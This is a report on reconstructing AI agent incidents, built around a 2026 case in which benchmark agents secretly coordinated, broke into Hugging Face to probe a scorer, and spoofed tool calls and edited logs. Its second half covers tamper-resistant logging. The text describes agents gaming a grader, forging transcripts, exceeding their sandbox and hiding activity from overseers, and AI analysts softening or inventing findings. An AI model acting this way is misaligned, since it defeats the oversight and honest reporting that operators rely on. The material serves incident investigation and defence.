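METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, gathered for its Frontier Risk Report, in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. They include fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from their logs, but that is no reason to assume that transcripts are intact, since agents in the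 Hugging Face incident falsified some of theirs. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two from anonymous companies. Because it chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and could not rule out worse incidents that went uncaught or unreported, the list is weak evidence of how often agents deceive people.

Sometimes the cause remains unknown. In the Replit case, Lemkin thought that the agent might have made up its answer about the rollback or might not have known that recovery was possible. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need to know whether the agent tried a rollback, what the tool returned, and whether the guide was in its context. The public posts do not include this information.

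Even a transcript may not be enough to establish what happened or why. Yang and colleagues could not determine what had happened for 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because code, images or other information was missing. When two researchers in Tang and colleagues' study labelled the same 100 episodes, they agreed in 92% of cases on whether the problem had been resolved, but in only 65% on its cause. If the evidence fits several causes, the investigator should list them and record the claim as false rather than as a lie, because "lie" implies an intent that has not been established.

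## Reconstructing an incident from altered and incomplete records

When an agent's report is wrong, an investigator can normally check the transcript. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, agents had falsified entries in some transcripts, most transcripts had gaps, and the evidence was split among several organisations that did not at first know they were looking at the same event.

OpenAI was testing two models with ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a secret string, the flag, as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory,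 the internal service that supplied their software packages. They soon worked out how to produce any flag, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. METR concludes that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

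### Who held which evidence

| Holder | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts with raw reasoning | Some false entries, many gaps |
| OpenAI | A copy of the message board from 20 July | Any agent could post under any name |
| Hugging Face | Logs of its own servers | No record of the agents' reasons |
| Hugging Face | Agents' logs from an outside sandbox | Only what passed through that sandbox |
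| An outside storage company | Files that agents kept in a customer's account | Open to other people as well |

The sandbox was a rented computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Agents took it over and attacked Hugging Face from it. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this machine while stopping the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length from the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, in some 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face matched these actions to its own server logs and used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the instructions that the agents had encrypted.

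The 17,600 figure is a minimum because Hugging Face recovered only part of the sandbox's logs and agents sometimes reached the company's servers by other routes. OpenAI's technical report describes one agent that downloaded a private file through Artifactory.

The two companies' evidence also led to different views of the motive. Hugging Face reasonably inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, because the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. But an agent that downloads such a dataset to study the scorer leaves the same trace as one that wants the answers. METR had the agents' reasoning and examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. The main motive was learning about the scorer for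 roughly 60% and finding solutions or runs for roughly 30%. An AI model made these classifications and METR did not check them in detail, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, Hugging Face seems to have identified a real motive, though not the most common one.

Readers can check some of the published accounts more closely than others. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face printed lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all prose.

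### How two investigations became one

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into its systems, and that it did not know which model the agent system used. The announcement listed no host names or accounts that another company could have searched for in its own logs. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data.

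On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and then to an account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where agents had been keeping files. The files OpenAI copied from this account included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face said its investigation had also found the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its own role by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that no longer worked.

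The matching Hugging Face credentials did not rule out a different intruder, because the agents had found them exposed on the public internet, where others could have found them too. The storage account also had an exposed credential. The host name is stronger evidence because it belonged to OpenAI's service. For the match to be a coincidence, an unrelated intruder would have had to use the same credentials and storage account within a few days, and also leave OpenAI's host name in the evidence.

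Investigators can strengthen the case that two parties' records describe the same event by comparing what each recorded about the same moment. METR found that agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off. One agent posted on the board that its token had become invalid. Neither side's log depends on the other's, so their agreement is good evidence that they describe the same event.

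OpenAI had also failed to connect evidence inside the company. On 27 June its staff investigated an alert and linked it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call decided that the run could continue. In early July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or the significance of its messages.

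### False entries and candid reasoning

Some agents learned to spoof tool calls by interfering with the software that carries them out. At first they could only add false text to a genuine result, but later they could replace the result entirely. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST".

METR found clear evidence of spoofing in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around 50% by looser criteria. All the successful cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It found no agent that had used a long series of false entries to make cheating look like honest work.

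The spoofing had limits that help an investigator, because an agent's preparations for it still appeared in the transcript and the agent could not use it to see output that the transcript lacked. But once the preparations were complete, the agent could disguise what it did next. An investigator who finds the preparations should therefore doubt every later tool result in that run, including results that look ordinary.

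The agents remained candid in their reasoning, even about building a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to read. METR searched for agents planning to disguise their reasoning and found none. This is odd, because a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. Investigators were lucky, because the same agents might have written less in their reasoning if they had expected the scorer to read it.

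The intended audience of a false entry also matters for judging intent. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that nearly all the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained the flag legitimately. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. A false entry meant for a machine is still false, but it would be wrong to cite these 96 transcripts as evidence that the agents were trying to deceive OpenAI's staff.

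Agents wrote some misleading text that people at Hugging Face might have read. One submitted a malicious change to a private code repository under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", which makes it sound like routine testing. Whoever submits a change writes its title, so a genuine repository log can still contain a false description. The changed code and the server's time stamp are better evidence than the title.

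Many agents also edited or deleted logs on their own machines, though they usually realised that this would achieve little. One noted that it could change the automatic log but that the log was "Not source of truth". It was right, because a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts that METR later read. An investigator who had copied only the logs from the agents' machines would have had the edited version.

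METR saw no agent succeed in changing earlier entries in a real transcript up to 13 July. Its evidence is weaker for the days after that, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says agents had administrator rights over the machines behind the message board by 19 July, and the copy of the board dates from 20 July, so agents could have altered old messages before the copy was made. METR thinks this is unlikely because agents had little reason to do it and their known attempts failed, but it had no transcripts from those days to check.

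### Gaps and missing times

Most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. Sometimes the container, the isolated computer environment in which the agent worked, reset to an earlier state, and the recent part of the transcript disappeared along with the agent's memory of that period. One agent found messages on the board that it had evidently written but could not remember sending. The messages survived because the board was outside the container. Other transcripts stopped early, and METR does not know how many did so or why.

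The missing records may cover important events. METR did not study how agents finally tried to cheat when they had to submit their work, partly because the ends of some transcripts were missing. A dataset could contain 90% of all activity but much less of what agents did in their last hour.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. To work out the order of the agents' actions, METR looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between by assuming the entries were evenly spaced. Suppose an agent sees 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way along, so the method puts it at 14:10. But if entry 210 was a command that took 25 minutes, the true time is about 14:27.

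METR tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the other known times. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Busy stretches, where agents saw the time often, were overrepresented in the tests. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This accuracy is enough to show that activity rose on 11 July, but not to decide which of two agents made a discovery first if the estimates are a minute apart.

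In METR's reconstruction, one act of tampering seemed to predate the message board. METR now thinks that the estimated time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the entry was not tampering. The method also takes times from tool results, which some agents had learned to falsify. METR discarded times that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with the start and end of the run, but a plausible false time might have remained.

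The names on the board also needed checking, because any agent could post under another's name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and 19 agents later adopted digital signatures. For most messages, METR could confirm the author only by finding the message in the transcripts.

### Tracing 100 messages

An investigator can estimate how much of a record is missing by checking it against a second record of the same events. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. A message with no matching action meant that all or part of a transcript was missing.

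The first set of evidence had a serious gap. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the attack. METR's sample contained 15 messages about Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of them to an agent in the set. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and succeeded with 25%. OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

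OpenAI responded with a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first. It had selected them simply because they mentioned the message board. The broader set considerably changed METR's understanding. METR learned only then that agents had succeeded in spoofing tool calls, and that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a project phase, was an agent's name.

With the larger set, METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action. It traced six more to an agent but not to the action, mostly because the transcript had already ended or a reset had wiped that period. It could not find the author of the remaining message.

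One message in 100 had no known author, so the set seems to include nearly all the agents that used the board. Seven in 100 had no exact action, so the set seems to lack about 7% of what those agents posted. METR says that the agents in the set account for "well over 95%" of board activity and that the set covers a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both figures. If a share m of all messages is untraceable, the chance of tracing all 100 in a random sample is

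(1 − m)^100.

This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3%. So even after a perfect result, up to about 3% could still be missing, at 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives a range for other results.

| Untraced messages in 100 | Best estimate of the missing share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Up to about 3% |
| 1 | 1% | Just above 0% to 5% |
| 7 | 7% | 3% to 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% to 18% |

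This sample alone doesn't quite support METR's "well over 95%", since one untraced message is compatible with a missing share of about 5%. Its figure of a bit over 90% is reasonable, although anything from 86% to 97% would fit. METR separately estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with the tracing.

The ranges apply only to messages on the main board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have left no messages there to trace, and OpenAI's selection rule would have excluded it from the main set of transcripts. An investigator with access to both companies' evidence could look for such agents by sampling 100 actions from Hugging Face's logs and searching for each in OpenAI's transcripts.

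### What sampling cannot exclude

The same arithmetic does not work for spoofed tool calls, because a reader can read a false entry without recognising it. Let s be the share of transcripts that contain spoofing and d the chance that the reader recognises it. The reader will then find spoofing in a share s × d of transcripts. If they find none in a random sample of 100, s × d is probably below 3%. But if the reader recognises only one case in ten, s could still be as high as 30%. If the spoofing is good enough that nobody recognises it, the sample sets no upper limit on s.

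A search of every transcript can still miss cases. METR had an AI model search all of them, so its count of 96 transcripts with spoofing has no sampling error, but the search missed a case that METR already knew about. If the model catches 80% of the small tests, the true number is about 120, and if it catches half, the number is 192. Neither figure includes more skilful spoofing that the model never catches.

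METR has two reasons to doubt that anything much worse took place. It would expect to see some intermediate attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery, and it saw no messages in which agents boasted of having made one. Both are reasonable, but some intermediate attempts might be missing from the transcripts, and METR did not search the messages thoroughly for such boasts.

Comparing transcripts with records outside the agents' control would be a stronger check. Suppose a transcript shows an agent listing its own files at 16:05, while Hugging Face's server log shows the same agent requesting a password file at the same time. The conflict would reveal the false entry, however convincing it looked. This check works only for actions that reached another system, and both records need accurate timestamps.

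### The missing tenth

In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) asks why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the agents' activity logs. The figure appears to come from METR's estimate, but METR's wording does not support the claim.

METR estimated that its data included a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. The estimate came from a sample of 100, which gives a range of 3% to 14% for the missing share. METR did not estimate how much OpenAI had kept. A transcript that stops early in METR's data may continue in OpenAI's storage, or OpenAI may never have recorded the rest. METR says it does not know what share of the transcripts were cut off.

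Part of the claim is probably right. Container resets wiped the recent part of the transcript, and METR estimates this loss at 3% to 4% of activity. Nothing in its report suggests that OpenAI later recovered these stretches. It would be accurate to say that the investigators' data lacked somewhat under a tenth of the known activity on the board, that resets had erased perhaps a third to a half of the missing activity, and that the cause of the rest is not fully known. Before accusing a company of failing to preserve evidence, an investigator should ask whether the missing part ever existed, whether the company still has it, and whether anyone requested it.

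### AI agents as readers

Nobody could have read all this evidence unaided. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens (roughly 2.25 million words), and about a hundred working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face also judged it impractical to reconstruct 17,600 actions by hand, and built its own AI-assisted system to rebuild the timeline.

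Both teams first had to get around safety filters. Hugging Face tried commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Anyone who may have to investigate such an attack should arrange for a suitable model beforehand.

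METR used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI in six days and received well over a thousand pages of AI analysis, most of which its staff could not check. They caught one AI agent leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Kahn, Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, wrote that the AI analysis often missed important details or was wrong or overconfident.

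The AI readers also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One described the malicious change titled "Draft: CI diagnostics" without making clear that it was deceptive. METR had another AI agent review the case, and that agent wrote that the first account might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents on the board had approved it. An investigator who read only the summaries would have got a milder picture of the attack.

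GPT-5.6 Sol was also reading evidence about itself, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Using a model from another developer would reduce this conflict of interest, though that model could still make the same kinds of mistake.

METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. For the results to be usable, people should verify every passage that supports an important finding and also read some passages that the AI did not flag. A small random sample of the unflagged passages can miss a lot. Suppose the AI divides the transcripts into 40,000 passages and flags 500. If people read 100 of the rest at random and find nothing, up to 3% of the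 unflagged passages, or nearly 1,200, could still contain something relevant. Concentrating on passages where tampering is likely, such as those just after an agent copied spoofing tools from the board, would be more productive. Investigators can also insert invented cases of tampering and count how many the AI finds.

### Rebuilding machines and keeping evidence

Stopping an attack can conflict with investigating it. The safest way to remove an intruder is to wipe the machine and rebuild it, but this destroys files and logs that might show what happened. Leaving the machine alone gives the intruder more time, including time to alter the evidence.

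Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The logs it had retrieved from the outside sandbox made it much easier to connect the requests in its server logs with the commands that caused them.

On 5 July, after agents had taken control of Artifactory, OpenAI disconnected the service and preserved its storage. The next day it switched to a fresh copy, which, it told METR, erased all the messages on the board that agents had been using until then. Both statements can be true if the old messages survive in the preserved storage, but the published reports do not make clear whether they do. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the attack was missing from the days leading up to it.

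On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. It also wiped the machines it knew agents had compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster. Before removing the agents' files from the outside storage company, it arranged to preserve copies. These contained the credentials that connected the two investigations. If OpenAI had deleted the files without keeping copies, to protect the people whose credentials they contained, it might have taken much longer to discover its part in the attack.

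The model is also evidence. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and kept it in encrypted storage. This stops further harm and may allow later experiments, although METR could not run any. Outside demands for preservation came later. In late August, more than a month after OpenAI began to rebuild its systems, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

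### A procedure for other incidents

1. **Copy before rebuilding.** Disconnect the affected machines, then copy their memory, disks and logs before wiping anything. Pause the agents if possible, since ending a run may discard the text that the model was working from. If the danger is too great to wait, rebuild at once and write down what this destroyed.

2. **List every record and who could change it.** Note who holds it, which clock it uses and when someone copied it. Mark any period in which the agents had administrator rights over the system that stored it.

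3. **Exchange identifiers with other victims.** Search for strings that are long, unusual and private to one party. A shared address at a large cloud provider proves little, because thousands of customers may use it. Confirm each match with an event that both parties recorded independently.

4. **Build one timeline.** Anchor it to events with reliable times and give every estimated time a margin of error. Do not put two events in order if their margins overlap.

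5. **Measure the gaps.** Draw a random sample from one record and trace each item to another, then repeat the exercise in the opposite direction. Record where the gaps fall as well as how large they are.

6. **Look for false entries.** Read the agents' reasoning for plans to tamper, and search the transcripts for preparations. Then compare the suspect entries with records that the agents could not alter.

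7. **Test the AI readers.** Use a model that was not involved in the incident, make it cite the exact entry for every claim, and publish how many planted cases it missed.

8. **Grade each finding by its evidence.** The loss of access on 13 July has strong support because both companies' records show it. The agents' interest in the scorer rests on their own reasoning, which is good evidence of motive but comes from one kind of record. The finding that no agent rewrote its past transcript rests on an unsuccessful search, so a report should present it as "none found" and say which periods the search did not cover.

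## Building a record that investigators can rely on

METR had to estimate when agents had acted, try to find out who had written messages, and work out how much of the evidence was missing. Saving such information during a run takes far less effort than reconstructing it afterwards, but somebody has to decide in advance what to save.

### What to capture

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined three measures for overseeing agents: activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that mark an action as an agent's. It presented a range of options and left open how detailed the logs should be. A year later, Ezell and colleagues drew up a more specific list by starting from the possible causes of an incident and asking what information would test each one. The table builds on that list.

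| What to save | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness and standing instructions, with all settings | Whether an update caused the problem, and how to run the agent again |
| Everything the model received, in order | Whether it had a particular instruction or warning |
| Raw reasoning | What the model wrote about its aims, doubts and plans |
| Each tool call as the model requested it and as the software carried it out | Whether the model or the harness introduced an error |
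| Each result as the tool returned it and as the model received it | Whether the model had the fact it seems to have ignored |
| Files, databases and accounts before and after the run | What changed |
| Permissions at each moment, and how the agent obtained them | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Human approvals, with the text that the person saw | What the person agreed to |
| A link from each agent to whoever gave it the task | Where an instruction came from |
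| Times from synchronised clocks | The order of events |

The record needs two versions of each tool call and result, one from the model's side and one from the tool's, because a harness can change text as it passes between them. Suppose a test program returns 4,000 lines with one error, on line 3,100, and the harness passes on only the first 200 lines to save space. An investigator who has only the full output would conclude that the agent ignored the error.

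System state includes more than files. Ezell and colleagues suggest saving the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. They also note that some relevant facts may predate the run. For instance, a browsing agent's log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

An agent's permissions can change while it works. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a separate entry for every change, giving the old permissions, the new ones, and the event and person responsible. In the paper's example, an agent can only read a user's calendar until the user approves letting it add events. By reading these entries in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

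*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when several agents share a task, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To find out which agent made the mistake, the user needs records from all three. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every message carry a shared identifier and a reference to the event before it, so that an auditor can follow the request from one company to the next.

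Small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a manager approves a payment at 14:00:30 and the agent sends it at 14:00:50. If the approval is timed accurately but the harness's clock is 40 seconds slow, the harness records the payment at 14:00:10, and the agent seems to have acted without approval. The record should therefore include regular measurements of each clock's error.

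Developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging by AI systems. This is a good reason to save whole inputs and outputs at first and cut back later, instead of starting from a short list of events.

### Keeping the agent away from the store

An agent must not be able to write to the store that holds the record. If it can change entries, it can remove evidence. Even permission to add entries is risky, because the agent could add false ones or hide a real one among thousands of others. The harness should copy the agent's output to the store and label it as the agent's. The store should run on a separate machine with different administrators and passwords.

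The software that writes the entries needs protection too. In the Hugging Face incident, agents produced spoofed tool calls by interfering with the software that carried out their commands, so false results entered the transcripts even though the agents could not edit them. A safer design records commands from outside the agent's environment. For example, the host machine can record what its containers run, and a gateway can record all the traffic that leaves them.

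These measures do not protect the record from the company that runs the agent. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes that the log's operator sign each statement with a key that the agent doesn't have, so the agent cannot forge its own trail, but the operator still can. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) therefore argues for an independent custodian if the evidence has to withstand scrutiny from regulators, courts and insurers.

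Having a second AI agent check the first does not solve this problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent matches purchase orders with invoices and delivery receipts. The company's internal audit team has another agent repeat the matching, using the provider's logs. Anyone who controls the host machine could have rewritten those logs, so the paper grades this arrangement zero, no better than letting the first agent report on itself.

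### Recording each action twice

The harness and the system the agent acts on should each record every action. Chan and colleagues expected the deployer's log to be more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's log for understanding the tool's own effects. For an investigator, the main benefit is that the two logs have different owners and weaknesses. The system the agent acts on should record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent", in Kühlewind and Birkholz's words.

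The harness can attach a random identifier to each request for the service to save, which makes the two logs easy to compare. If an entry appears only in the harness's log, the request may never have arrived, or the entry may be false. If an entry appears only in the service's log, the agent may have used a route that the harness does not cover.

With two logs, investigators can also estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose the harness recorded 950 actions in a month and the service recorded 980, with 931 in both. The harness therefore recorded 931 of the 980 actions in the service's log, or 95%. If it also recorded 95% of all actions, the total was 950 / 0.95 = 1,000. Together the logs contain 999 different actions, so about one is probably missing from both.

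Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and then counting how many in a second catch have marks. The method assumes that the two logs miss actions independently. If an overloaded network makes both fail at the same moments, the true number of missing actions will be higher than the estimate. The estimate also doesn't account for actions an agent took through a route that neither side records.

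### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on everything before it. A toy version with five payments can be checked by hand. For each payment, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the amount, and keep the last three digits. The first payment is 120 and has no previous fingerprint, so its fingerprint is 120. The second payment is 45, so its fingerprint is 7 × 120 + 45 = 885.

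| Entry | Amount | Original fingerprint | If entry 3 becomes 90 | If entry 3 disappears | If entry 5 disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 45 | 885 | 885 | 885 | 885 |
| 3 | 900 | 095 | 285 | – | 095 |
| 4 | 60 | 725 | 055 | 255 | 725 |
| 5 | 15 | 090 | 400 | 800 | – |

If someone changes the third payment from 900 to 90 but leaves the saved fingerprints unchanged, a checker who repeats the calculation gets 285 for that entry. The log has 095, so the checker knows something is wrong. If someone deletes the third entry instead, the mismatch appears at the fourth, where the checker gets 255 and the log has 725.

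A more careful forger would also recalculate all the later fingerprints. The altered chain would then be consistent, and a checker who had only the log would find nothing wrong. But the final fingerprint would be 400 or 800 instead of 090. Removing the last entry is even easier, because the remaining four need no recalculation.

To detect these changes, the checker needs a copy of the latest fingerprint that the forger cannot reach. The company should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint and the number of entries with an outsider, such as a customer, an auditor or a public registry. With real hashes, the outsider receives only 32 bytes and a count, and cannot read the entries.

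If a company lodges a fingerprint every hour, someone who takes control of the store at 15:50 can rewrite everything since 15:00 without detection. More frequent deposits would shorten this window and add little burden, since each one is so small. The company could also cheat by keeping two versions of its log and lodging their fingerprints with different outsiders, so the outsiders need to compare what they have received. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with more than one service and checking that the services agree.

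A hash chain can show that somebody changed the third payment in a log, but an investigator needs a separate copy to recover the original amount.

### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain is slow. To link the 500,000th of a million entries to the latest fingerprint, the checker has to recompute the fingerprint of every later entry, which may require reading other customers' data.

A Merkle tree arranges the fingerprints differently. For eight entries, software computes eight fingerprints, joins them in pairs, and computes a fingerprint of each pair, leaving four. Repeating the pairing step gives two fingerprints, then one, called the root.

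To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the company supplies the entry and three fingerprints: those of the fourth entry, the first pair, and the last four entries together. The checker combines the third entry's fingerprint with the fourth's, combines the result with the first pair's, and combines that result with the fingerprint of the last four. If the final value matches the root that the company lodged with an outsider, the entry was in the log when the company lodged the root.

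Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The checker does not need to see any other entries, so a company can prove that a disputed payment is in its log without showing an investigator anyone else's payments.

### What fingerprints cannot prove

These methods can show that a record has not changed since the company lodged its fingerprint, but not that the record was true or complete. A spoofed tool result enters the chain like any other entry, and the chain protects the false version from later changes. If someone switches off the recorder for an hour, the entries before and after the gap still link up correctly. A company can also prove that each of 50 entries is genuine while withholding a fifty-first.

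Some simple additions make gaps easier to find. The harness can write one entry before each action and another afterwards, so that if the recorder crashes during an action, the first entry has no matching second entry. The store can number the entries and add one every minute even when nothing happens, which would make an hour without entries obvious. If evidence that should accompany an action is unavailable, the record can include that fact, as Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest. But an action that never passed through the harness leaves no gap in the numbering, so the investigator still needs the receiving system's log.

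Kühlewind and Birkholz also propose attestation, which is evidence of what software produced a record and how it was configured at the time. Attestation could reveal that somebody had replaced the recording software with an altered version, but not that the approved version had a fault. They acknowledge that their design does not deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who collude across all the roles.

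### Sealed fingerprints of reasoning

Providers have reasons to keep raw reasoning private, and only they can check the encrypted blocks that some of them return to developers. A fingerprint of the raw reasoning could let an outsider check the text without the provider's help once it is disclosed. When a run ends, the provider would compute the fingerprint and give it to the deployer or an outside custodian, but keep the text. An investigator who later obtains the text could compute its fingerprint and compare the two. A match would show that the provider has not changed the text since handing over the fingerprint.

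The provider could still seal a false text, but it would have to write one straight away, before it knew which of perhaps millions of runs anyone would investigate. Sealing during normal operation is therefore much more convincing than sealing after an incident has begun.

A fingerprint computed from a short text alone can reveal the text. If someone suspects that a reasoning step is one of a million likely sentences, they can compute all million fingerprints and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, and keeping the number secret until it discloses the text.

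The provider can also seal each step of the reasoning separately and combine the fingerprints in a Merkle tree. It could then disclose, for example, the step in which the model decided to delete a folder without disclosing the customer's data in the next step. Investigators should be careful with such extracts, since a later step may reverse the decision.

Kühlewind and Birkholz note that even a sealed fingerprint reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. The fingerprint is useless without the text, so an agreement to seal reasoning should also specify how long the provider must keep the text.

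### Replaying a run

An investigator may want to rerun the agent from the saved record. The easiest way is to feed the recorded model and tool outputs back through the harness and check that it handles them as it did before. This can expose a fault in the harness, such as dropping part of a result, without using the model.

Running the model again is harder. According to Ezell and colleagues, the investigator needs the complete inputs, the same model version and runtime environment, and settings such as the temperature and random seed. The temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and the seed starts the sequence of random choices. More sensitive cases may also require the harness's code or direct access to the model, which a provider could offer on its own premises.

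Running a model again with identical settings may produce different output. Services often process many customers' requests together, and the mix can cause tiny rounding differences that occasionally change a token. If each token had a 99.9% chance of matching the original, a 2,000-token response would match completely only about 14% of the time. Once one token differs, the agent may take different actions. The recorder has to save the model's output when it appears, because investigators can't rely on being able to generate it again.

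A rare action may also fail to recur by chance. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance that it will not delete it in any of 20 reruns. An investigator would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion at least once. Failing to reproduce an event is therefore weak evidence that the record of it is false.

Providers also retire old models, so replay is possible only if a provider keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for as long as it keeps the records. OpenAI did this for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Websites and other tools change as well. Saved tool results can stand in for them, but only while the agent repeats its original steps, because there is no saved result for a page it did not open the first time.

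An investigator who has the weights and the exact inputs can also calculate how likely the model was to write each recorded token. A sentence that somebody inserted into the reasoning might stand out because the model was very unlikely to write it. A forger could avoid this by having the same model write the sentence.

### How long to keep each part

Transcripts are cheap to store but can be expensive to read. The agents in the Hugging Face attack left about 1,300 transcripts. If each had three million tokens, at about four bytes per token, they would take up roughly 16 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick. Reading them used about $400,000 of computing credit, and *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) notes that METR's staff had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Copies of system state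 can also be expensive, because a single database may be larger than all the transcripts. ISO/IEC warns that logging can slow a system down.

Privacy is a stronger reason to delete records. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments produces a detailed account of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such records for surveillance. Shared identifiers add to the risk because they let different services link one user's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them.

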